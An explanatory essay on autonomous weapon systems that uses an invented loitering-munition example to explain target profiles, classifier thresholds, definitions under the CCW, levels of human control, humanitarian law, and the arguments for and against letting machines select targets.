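# The danger of military systems that decide from sensor data and options set by people

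## How a weapon gets from sensor data to an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its software compares sensor data with a target description that people supplied earlier, and the weapon attacks if the match is close enough. Simple versions existed by the Second World War, when acoustic homing torpedoes steered towards the noise of ships' propellers. In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde counts even the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it.

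Newer weapons can distinguish many more kinds of object, so people can leave more of the decision to them. Such a weapon may strike the wrong object, or the right kind of object in circumstances where no person would have ordered the attack. Many copies of the same software may also repeat the same mistake. States have discussed rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave an expert group two more years to draw up an instrument, but did not settle whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

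In this field, "decide" means only that the software uses sensor data to compute which of several actions to take next. People enter those actions before the system runs, along with the target types, areas, times and rules. Together, these are the system's preset options.

### One weapon, from launch to impact

The following example and its numbers are invented, but its structure is ordinary. An army wants to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers behind a front line. It has a loitering munition, a small propeller aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to strike.

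Before launch, the staff mark out an area of six by four kilometres on the map and allow a forty-minute window. They choose "rocket launcher" from a menu of five target types and draw a 300-metre circle around a clinic and another around a school, inside which the weapon may not attack. They leave the minimum score for a match at 0.90. The manufacturer chose the camera, the software and the menu options long before.

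Thirty times a second, the heat camera produces a grid of 640 by 512 heat readings, each for a small patch of ground. A satellite receiver and an altimeter supply position and height. The designers' choice of sensors also determined what the weapon cannot detect. A heat camera may well miss a red cross on a roof if the paint is as warm as the tiles around it. During the flight, the software sets only the weapon's path inside the box and the direction of the camera.

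Most of each thermal image shows field and road. Detection software discards this background by keeping only patches that are warmer than their surroundings and between 5 and 14 metres long, limits that an engineer set. A metal barn roof heated by hours of sun passes, and so does an idling lorry, but a launcher with a cold engine under a net may not.

The system then compares what it senses with a target profile, the characteristics, such as shape, heat or radar emission, that it treats as marking a target. In this weapon the profile is built into an image classifier, a program that scores the cut-out patch between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more the patch resembles the launchers in the pictures developers used to build the program. People set the classifier and the pass mark, and required the score to clear that mark in eight of ten consecutive frames to screen out flickers, but the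 weapon produces the score itself. Eleven minutes into the flight, a warm shape beside a farm track scores 0.62. At minute nineteen, two shapes at the edge of a wood score a steady 0.94 and 0.91.

The weapon then has four options, and a programmer has put the conditions for them in order:

1. If the battery can no longer carry the weapon home, fly to a preset empty spot and self-destruct.
2. If the forty minutes are up, or wind has pushed the weapon out of the box, return.
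3. If a candidate has passed the mark and lies outside the circles, attack it, highest score first.
4. Otherwise keep searching.

The fourth line applies at minute eleven, and the third applies at minute nineteen. The weapon cannot call off the attack if a tractor pulls up beside the launcher, or if the two governments sign a ceasefire at minute fifteen, unless someone wrote a line for that event and provided a sensor or radio message to trigger it.

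The pass mark contains a judgement about harm. Let *V* be the value that the army places on destroying a launcher, *H* the harm it assigns to hitting something else, and *p* the chance that the object really is a launcher. If continuing the search counts as zero, attacking is better when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*V* + *H*). A mark of 0.90 then implies that *H* is nine times *V*, meaning that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. At 0.75 it would be three times as bad. Whoever left the mark at 0.90 accepted the nine-to-one ratio, probably without thinking of it in those terms. This calculation assumes that the score is a true probability, which a classifier's score often isn't.

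Engagement, the use of force against the selected target, takes perhaps twelve seconds. The weapon dives while tracking software keeps the patch in the centre of the frame. The designers fixed the size of the warhead and the height, say 150 metres, below which the dive can no longer be aborted. The weapon determines when and where it strikes, so the person who launched it may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In one real case, the software may have had less to determine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), investigators think operators directed a Russian drone towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and its software then picked the object to strike.

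Much of the selection in this example took place on the ground before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated in autonomous weapons, because people choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile and set the confidence that a match must reach. Sari (2026) argues that definitions should therefore rest on the division of labour between operator and system. That seems right, and it explains why asking whether the machine or the human chose the target is unproductive in this case. The staff specified rocket launchers in the box, and the weapon then selected the left-hand shape at the edge of the wood.

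### Rules that people write and rules that software learns

Lines one to four above are hand-written. Anyone who reads them can tell what the weapon will do once it has a score, but not what the score will be.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, fires at fast, incoming objects using a rule written entirely by people. A simplified, invented example of such a rule is to fire if an object is within 1,500 metres, is closing at more than 200 metres a second, and would pass within 100 metres of the ship if neither changed course. If **r** is the object's position and **v** its velocity, both relative to the ship, the closing speed is −(**r** · **v**)/|**r**| and the passing distance is |**r** × **v**|/|**v**|.

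A programmer can work out much of what the weapon will do from those three conditions, without firing it. A missile at 1,200 metres that closes at 300 metres a second and will pass 30 metres from the ship meets all of them, while an airliner that will pass eight kilometres away does not. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship at 250 metres a second also meets them once it is close enough. The programmer can see this from the code and add a condition about the jet's identification signal. But the programmer can't tell from the code whether the radar measures speed correctly, or whether missiles are the only things near the ship that meet the conditions, so people have to check both by other means.

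Other long-established weapons also work from narrow profiles. A radar-seeking munition such as the Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives on a radar whose emissions match its stored parameters. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles that operators had chosen. Each submunition would then search for its own vehicle. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates automatic target-acquisition technology to the 1970s. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) argues that guns and missile defences such as Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome have drawn relatively little controversy because they mostly shoot at incoming munitions and work within strict parameters that they cannot change.

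The image classifier in the loitering weapon is a learning system, meaning that its decision rule was fitted to examples or rewards rather than written by a person. Developers collect perhaps 100,000 heat pictures and label each one "launcher" or "not launcher". They feed the pictures through a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For a picture *x* and weights *w*, the network computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*; *w*). A penalty then measures how wrong the score was. For a picture that does show a launcher, a common choice is −ln *s*, which is about 1.20 for a score of 0.3 and about 0.11 for a score of 0.9. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

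A programmer can print every weight in the trained classifier and compute the score for any picture. In an ordinary classifier with fixed weights, the same picture gets the same score each time. But the printout contains no readable rule such as "long box on a tilted rail, hot exhaust behind the cab". The weights may amount to something like that, but they may also amount partly to "row of trees on the left" if most of the launchers in the training pictures happened to stand beside woods. Engineers can estimate which parts of a picture raised the score, which helps but falls well short of a rule they could check line by line. Developers mostly learn how the classifier behaves by testing it on more pictures, and those tests show how it handles pictures like the ones they used.

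The gun and the classifier also need different kinds of repair. To stop the gun from shooting at friendly jets, a programmer adds a condition and can see that the other conditions haven't changed. The developers add pictures of timber lorries and retrain the classifier to stop it from scoring them at 0.93. Retraining may change all the weights, so they also have to retest it on the launchers and the barns.

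Many weapons with a learned part will probably resemble the invented one, with hand-written rules around that part. A legal adviser and a commander could both understand the rule "Attack if the score is at least 0.90", but neither could trace how the learned part produced the score.

A weapon's classifier can learn before deployment or during use. In the example, it learned only before deployment. The developers froze the weights, tested that version and loaded it into the weapon, so the classifier running at minute nineteen is the one that passed the tests. If the army later retrains it on pictures from the front, it can test the new version before flying it. A weapon that learned in use would adjust its own weights from what it encountered, either during a flight or between flights. E-International Relations describes future systems that would learn from their decisions and alter their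 own code in this way. Such a weapon could drift away from the version that people tested, which is part of the question of proof in advance. Discussions of "weapons that learn" often fail to distinguish the two kinds of learning, although a frozen classifier learns nothing after deployment.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

None of the main definitions mentions artificial intelligence or learning. All of them turn on what happens after activation.

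The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, quotes the January 2023 version, which covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

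The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same test, which is whether a weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Outlook India's summary adds that sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares them with a predefined profile. Applying force includes damaging objects and injuring people as well as killing them.

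The CCW expert group took much longer to agree on a formula. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and other technology, able to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The word "lethal" had caused a dispute, because death is an effect of using a weapon and the same weapon may only wreck a vehicle. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair kept the word and added that a system still counts even if some uses of it kill nobody.

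The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026 (listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The report is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes, and it also covers human control, risk and accountability. The important addition to the definition concerns what people may fix in advance without a weapon falling outside it. Shortly before adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which contains the characterization. The UN transcript of his remarks was produced by speech recognition and has no official status, so the distinctions he drew are more reliable evidence than any single word in it.

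He said that a system still counts as autonomous when people determine a category of targets, or the characteristics that mark it, if the system itself works out which objects within that category to identify, select and engage. By contrast, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have themselves determined. He gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. The distinction implies that attacking such targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous in the group's sense.

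The hypothetical weapon counts as autonomous because "rocket launchers in this box" is a category, and nobody knew at launch whether the box held five launchers or none. If a reconnaissance drone had instead found a battery of four launchers in a quarry, and the staff had sent four munitions to destroy that battery, the munitions would not count as autonomous. They would divide the launchers among themselves, but the staff would have chosen the group. The American submunitions would not count as autonomous either, because they were to be released over vehicles that operators had already selected. The same would be true of much of what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous.

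The chair also said that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. But the same munition, running the same software, could either hunt through the box or go to the quarry. Under a strict reading, the capability test would seem to keep it in the category even when it is sent to the quarry. The "specific group" sentence, if read loosely, could also let a staff describe everything in a valley as one formation. The chair's explanation guards against this by requiring personnel to determine the grouping themselves, though it does not specify how much they have to know about the group's members. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to later understandings.

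### The human in, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role after a weapon is activated. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, so at minute nineteen the invented weapon would send back a picture of the wood's edge and circle until someone answered yes. With a human on the loop, a person can only stop an attack, so the weapon would announce it and dive unless someone pressed a button in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack after activation, which is how the invented weapon works if the enemy is jamming its radio.

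Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a finer scale of five levels. At the first level, a person finds and selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person picks one. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks under a supervisor who can override it. At the fifth, it acts on the goals that people set at activation. The phrase "in the loop" covers the first three levels, which is a weakness because picking from several candidates and approving a single one are rather different jobs.

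Under the US definition, the fourth and fifth levels are both autonomous. The three phrases have no agreed legal standing, as Outlook India points out, and a person's actual control depends on the design and on whether there is time to step in. Software that only recommends targets to people belongs to a separate class, decision-support systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares these systems with autonomous weapons.

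### What the law requires before an attack

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Three of its duties matter most here, and each applies to a different part of the sequence.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. With the invented weapon, compliance depends mostly on the target profile, which describes how a thing looks in infrared. A launcher that the enemy has abandoned, or one that a museum is towing away, may also match that profile.

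The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage change with the time of day and the course of the battle. The invented weapon calculates neither. It has only the circles around the clinic and the school, which represent a judgement the staff made before launch with what they knew then.

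The rules on precautions require attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon and by cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined the protocol. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and singling out the particular object. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects. At launch, the staff in the example could verify that rocket launchers are military objectives and that the enemy had some in the area, but not what the shape at the edge of the wood was, because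 no one had seen it yet.

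## The case for letting machines decide

At minute nineteen in the invented example, nobody has seen the shape at the edge of the wood, but supporters of autonomous weapons would still let the munition attack it. They have several independent reasons. Most are military, but others concern civilians, whom a machine might treat better than a frightened soldier would.

### When jamming cuts the radio link

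A drone pilot needs to receive video from the drone and send commands to it. A jammer drowns out both signals with noise, and armies put jammers near the things they most want to protect, so the link tends to fail late in the flight. A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack must then turn back, crash, or circle until its battery runs out. Supporters therefore argue that only autonomous weapons are useful on a jammed front.

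Jamming removes the option of asking a person, but a wrong strike is just as bad, so the pass mark from the invented example should stay the same. Supporters can reply that a commander with a useless drone rarely does nothing. He may shell the whole wood instead, and then it is fair to compare what the drone might hit with what the shells would hit.

The best-known figures on jamming come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Her March 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, put the success rate of drone attacks at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. An army needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. These are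 round numbers from a single analyst, and Ukrainian forces often accepted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, the gap is wide enough that autonomous navigation probably helps a great deal even if both ranges are somewhat off.

But in those attacks a person had already chosen the target. Freedberg (2025) reports in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that people select the target and the AI controls the final approach. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the software flies roughly the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Typically the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and tracking software steers towards it, as in the invented munition's dive. If the link fails 600 metres from the target, the drone keeps steering towards it. Bondar herself said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled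 war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine's military wanted this guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent. If the guided half of a fleet hits 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, the average is 45 per cent, three times the old rate, with a person still picking every target.

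Reports from 2026 describe drones that do more on their own, but don't give comparable hit rates. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes AI-guided drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. The Ukrainian Saker Scout can use computer vision to search for preset military targets without human confirmation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Russia reportedly uses its Lancet drones similarly.

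An attack near Bakhmut in 2024 is the clearest case of a machine choosing its targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts how a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers there. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He was describing his own product, though, and one attack doesn't show how often such drones would pick the wrong target. Accounts also differ on how common such attacks are. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* cites an NPR report that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza had remained under human control.

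Autonomy also protects a weapon from only some kinds of jamming. TecnoAndroid mentions a Ukrainian drone that struck an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May 2026, possibly because Russian electronic interference had disrupted its autonomous systems. A munition that no longer needs its pilot may still need a satellite signal to locate itself. If the enemy transmits false position data, the munition can leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside.

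### Attacks that come too fast, or too many at once

The missile in the Phalanx example would reach the ship in four seconds. No sailor can look at an image of it, decide what to do and fire in that time, and several missiles may arrive at once. Supporters therefore see naval and missile defences as proof that armed forces have long accepted machine decisions when the only alternative was being hit.

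Ukraine now faces a slower version of the problem in the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone. According to a press report reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2026), AI-assisted interceptors had struck Shahed-type drones dozens of times since the previous November. AI guided the interceptors at the end of their flight. The report adds that with more autonomy, interceptors could launch automatically once radar detected an attack.

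A Shahed drone cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour, so one that a radar picks up at 20 kilometres takes around six and a half minutes to arrive. A person has plenty of time to approve an attack on it. If sixty come at once, the same person has six and a half seconds for each, so the speed argument here depends on the number of drones.

The same arithmetic applies to attack. An ordinary drone pilot flies one drone at a time. Suppose each munition flies itself for four minutes between requests for approval, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. One operator can then handle about thirteen munitions, since (240 + 20)/20 = 13. If each answer takes five seconds, one operator can handle 49. If the munitions need no approval, an army can launch as many as it can build, however few operators it has.

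Autonomy matters most to a country that has more drones than trained people. CSIS found that autonomous navigation lowers the skill an operator needs, so more soldiers can use these weapons, and Euromaidan Press reported training times of just 30 minutes. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says that in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, AI freed people for more complex work, and cheap, precise systems helped much smaller militaries compete with larger ones. It also warns of grave harm from rapid integration.

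### Sparing soldiers

A machine can go where a commander would hesitate to send a person. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that autonomous weapons could reduce risks to personnel and help forces operate in areas that an enemy contests or closes off, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Mike LeBlanc, co-founder of the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, told the *Financial Times* that the highest purpose of such robots is to keep somebody from kicking in a door with an armed enemy behind it, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. LeBlanc has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company was then in talks to supply up to 1,000 humanoid robots to the Israeli military for Gaza's tunnels.

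A remotely controlled robot would also keep the soldier away from the door. An autonomous one has an advantage where radio doesn't reach, as in a tunnel, or where the operator is also at risk. Drone pilots often work within range of enemy weapons, and an enemy can locate them by their transmissions. A pilot who can launch an autonomous drone and leave is safer than one who must stay beside an antenna for forty minutes.

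### Arkin's case for a machine that can wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could spare civilians because they don't need to protect themselves. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car that won't slow down. If he waits to be sure and the driver is a bomber, he dies, so he may well shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A robot could wait to be sure, because the army would lose only a robot if the driver were a bomber.

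A robot could hold fire until the evidence is stronger than a soldier would require, because less is lost if the robot is destroyed. Let *S* be the harm from holding fire against a real attacker, *H* the harm from shooting an innocent driver and *p* the chance that the driver is an attacker. Shooting is better when *p* > *H*/(*S* + *H*). If the soldier values his own life as much as the driver's, he shoots when *p* is above 0.5. If the robot is worth a tenth as much as a life, the threshold rises to about 0.91. It falls again if other soldiers are standing behind the robot, because *S* then includes their lives.

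Arkin lists other human failings besides fear. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He also cites the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's equipment showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin claims that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, not that it would behave perfectly.

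His proposal for getting there, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), is a piece of software that he calls an ethical governor, after the device on James Watt's steam engine that cut the steam when the engine ran too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works in this order:

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor collects what the sensors and the mission data show about the target and its surroundings.
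2. The governor checks the proposal against written prohibitions, which come from humanitarian law, and written obligations, which come from the orders for the mission. It lets the attack proceed only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it.
3. It then searches the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for the combination that would still destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, it vetoes the attack.

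The second step permits an attack *a* only if no prohibition *F*ᵢ(*a*) is true and some obligation *O*ⱼ(*a*) is true. If no rule applies, the robot therefore holds fire. Arkin and his colleagues ran the governor in a computer simulation in which a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The orders called for an attack, but the governor blocked it because the rules protected the cemetery. They based the case on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan.

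The governor partly addresses the worry about learned software, because a lawyer could read its prohibitions line by line. But it relies on other parts of the system for the facts it needs to apply them. The rule "Never attack a person who is surrendering", though easy to write, works only if another part has recognised the surrender. In the invented munition, a governor would allow an attack on any timber lorry that the classifier scored at 0.93, provided the lorry stood outside the circles. Arkin seems well aware of this difficulty. He has recommended starting with narrow missions such as clearing buildings, and has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they meet the standard, but not a ban.

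David Omand, who directed the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ in the 1990s, has come to a similar view. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants or apply proportionality. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал* reports, from his interview with the *Guardian*, that he had changed his mind by 2026. He now thinks AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate, whether the system has identified it correctly and whether civilians would die, within a moral framework that people design. He attributes his change of mind to generative AI and the increasing pace of war. He would still keep a person on the loop. But if his framework depended on generative models, it would lose the main attraction of Arkin's governor, that people can read the rules.

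### The legal argument against a ban

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, set out the best-known legal defence in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). Their argument depends on separating two legal tests: whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, regardless of who uses it or where, and whether a particular attack with it is unlawful.

A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires, or if it causes needless suffering. Autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful on any of these grounds. A weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus would be unlawful to use in a town, but an army could lawfully use it against tanks in an empty desert, and a navy could lawfully use a similar weapon against warships far from any merchant shipping. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a total ban would outlaw many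 attacks that are now lawful in order to stop attacks that are already illegal.

They treat proportionality as the hard case. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a set procedure that accounts for the weapon, its blast and nearby buildings, and a machine could run that procedure. The military advantage of an attack changes with the battle, and they don't expect a machine to judge it unaided. People would set a limit in advance on civilian harm for each kind of target, keep it low, and revise it as the fighting developed. People would also set a threshold for handling doubt about a target's identity, like the 0.90 in the invented example.

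Supporters of autonomous weapons base their boldest argument on the legal duty to take precautions, which extends to the choice of weapon. They argue that if an autonomous weapon would achieve the same result as the alternatives and harm fewer civilians, the law would require the commander to use it, so a ban would prevent the commander from meeting that duty.

This argument is convincing against the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, but less so as a reason not to ban them, since states can agree to give up weapons that existing law allows. They did so with blinding lasers in 1995, under the same convention that now covers autonomous weapons. The desert example is also least relevant to places like the farmland in the invented case, which has a clinic, a school and a lot of farm traffic.

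Others applied the argument to policy. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* urged the United States to reject both a ban and a moratorium. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) objected to bans based on the current state of technology, because the technology may improve. It cited self-driving cars, whose sensors and software already had to avoid pedestrians.

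### What the United States told the November conference

The United States made the humanitarian argument to the CCW conference in a working paper that Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* dates to 4 November 2026. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, relays *Newsweek*'s account of the paper. In it, the United States denied that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Citing what states already do, it argued that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can help armed forces apply existing legal limits and can lower the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them. It said that states would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose if they obstructed innovation that serves it. It also argued for non-binding rules.

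An earlier US submission, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), gives examples of the functions Washington has in mind. They include munitions that destroy or disarm themselves so that they don't lie in a field for years, software that helps commanders see where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, and automatic selection and engagement of targets. Another example resembles Arkin's checkpoint, because a force that can risk machines instead of soldiers has less need to shoot at once in self-defence.

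The 2026 claim compares weapons that have autonomous functions with weapons that don't. A shell that steers itself to the tank its crew aimed at is good evidence for that claim, but little evidence about a munition that finds its own tank. Supporters would have to show by testing that machines that choose targets harm fewer civilians. Russia, India and Turkey share the American view that existing humanitarian law provides a framework, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), but a government can hold that view without believing that autonomy protects anyone.

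### Britain and the adversary who won't wait

In late May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* at a drone-industry forum in Riga that there should always be a human in the process, but that a military must be able to remove that person if necessary. The reason, as Semafor gives it, is that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana* reports that Carns also said some British missile systems could already steer themselves, identify their targets and hit them.

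Semafor said officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A 2022 defence document required only "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase TecnoAndroid considers vague enough to mean almost anything. The Ministry of Defence had begun reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, saying they were outdated. Swissinfo thought it unclear whether Carns had announced a change of policy. The government had recently told a UN body that it did not have or intend to develop autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement.

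The government has since kept that wording while spending more. Britain will put over $6.6 billion into autonomous systems by 2030 under its Defence Investment Plan, according to War on the Rocks, and in August it gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI. Pollard still said, after Britain joined the November consensus, that people must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets, so Britain has not publicly dropped the requirement. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey objects that reducing oversight would put heavy pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, predictability and the protection of civilians. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm, and without such records Britain would struggle to show that its machines do less harm than its soldiers.

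Some evidence supports the argument about adversaries. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) documents the Russian effort, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July suggests how Russia may use the results. If both sides would gain from autonomous target choice whatever the other does, each has reason to adopt it, even if both would prefer that neither had it. A country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and gets nothing in return.

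But an enemy's misconduct doesn't usually release an army from its duties under humanitarian law. British soldiers may not shoot prisoners even if the enemy does. Carns's supporters would reply that having a person choose each target is British policy, not a requirement of that law, so Britain may drop it. They seem right, but their argument still depends on autonomous target choice giving a real advantage, which rests on the points about jamming, speed and numbers. It also doesn't rule out that fast weapons on both sides could start a fight neither wanted.

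### Guidance without target choice

The closest objection accepts nearly all these benefits but denies that a machine has to choose the targets to provide them. The pilots in CSIS's figures raised their success rate from 15 to 75 per cent with software that followed a target they had picked. As long as the radio works, a soldier who steers a robot from another building is as safe as one who lets it act on its own. A remote operator also risks only the machine, and so can be as patient as Arkin says a robot can be, and can take a second look. Missile defence does need machines to decide, but a profile of fast incoming objects is very different from a profile of lorries or people. On this view, an army could keep the guidance, the interceptors and the robots, and still have a person pick every vehicle, building or human being it attacks.

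Supporters reply that a pilot can only lock on to a target he has seen. If jamming begins five kilometres from the target and the lock works only within one, he loses the link before he can lock on, and guidance for the last kilometre doesn't help him. Mobile launchers hide, and may come out only after the weapon has taken off, as the two at minute nineteen perhaps did. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) treats as a separate use autonomous functions that select and engage specific targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. Supporters make a similar point about numbers, since a pilot who must bring every drone to within a kilometre of its target is still flying one drone at a time.

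The strength of this reply depends on how far out the jamming starts and how many important targets appear only after launch. Both vary between fronts and change as each side adapts. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* listed terminal guidance and target locking among the specific, predictable tasks that suited AI in drones in mid-2025. The Bakhmut swarm and the Saker Scout go beyond those tasks and show that a machine can find and attack a target that no pilot has picked. Supporters would need hit rates and error rates for those weapons to justify letting a machine do this, but the often-quoted figure of 70 to 80 per cent is for drones whose pilots chose the target.

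## The case against any machine deciding to kill

Many critics of autonomous weapons would accept them if their hit rates and error rates were good enough. Others would forbid a munition even if its manufacturer proved that it attacked the wrong target only once in ten thousand attacks, far less often than soldiers do. They believe that a person should decide whether another person dies.

Speakers usually combine the objection to any machine deciding to kill with claims about mistakes. If a machine never misidentified anything, the complaint that software can't recognise a surrendering soldier would no longer apply, but people could still object that nobody had considered whether a particular soldier should die.

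### A death that nobody considered

Suppose the staff could also select "armed person" from the invented munition's menu. The target profile would be a warm, upright shape carrying something long. At minute nineteen, a man on the farm track scores 0.93 and the weapon dives on him. He is an enemy soldier, so the army could lawfully have shot him. But the staff who launched the weapon knew nothing about him, and the software computed only how closely he resembled the pictures in its training set.

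The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that when a machine decides to kill, the killing is arbitrary even if the target is lawful. He held that a person must weigh the value of a life before taking it and can't hand that task to an automatic process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they are neither moral nor mortal. The ICRC argued in a 2018 paper on ethics that it matters how an army comes to kill someone, as well as whether it does.

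Others worry about the effect on the attacker. A writer on the ICRC's blog (2026) objects that the human who authorised the killing never has to look at it. Popes Francis and Leo XIV have argued that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of their actions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

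The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in the CCW, developed the argument in a paper for the November 2026 conference. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes its claim that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience and "recognizing others as people". The Church also distinguishes the choices that a program makes from the decisions of people. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales reports that the Church's representative in Geneva has said human dignity depends on human control over those choices. On this view, when a weapon selects one of its preset options and kills someone, it has made a choice, but nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

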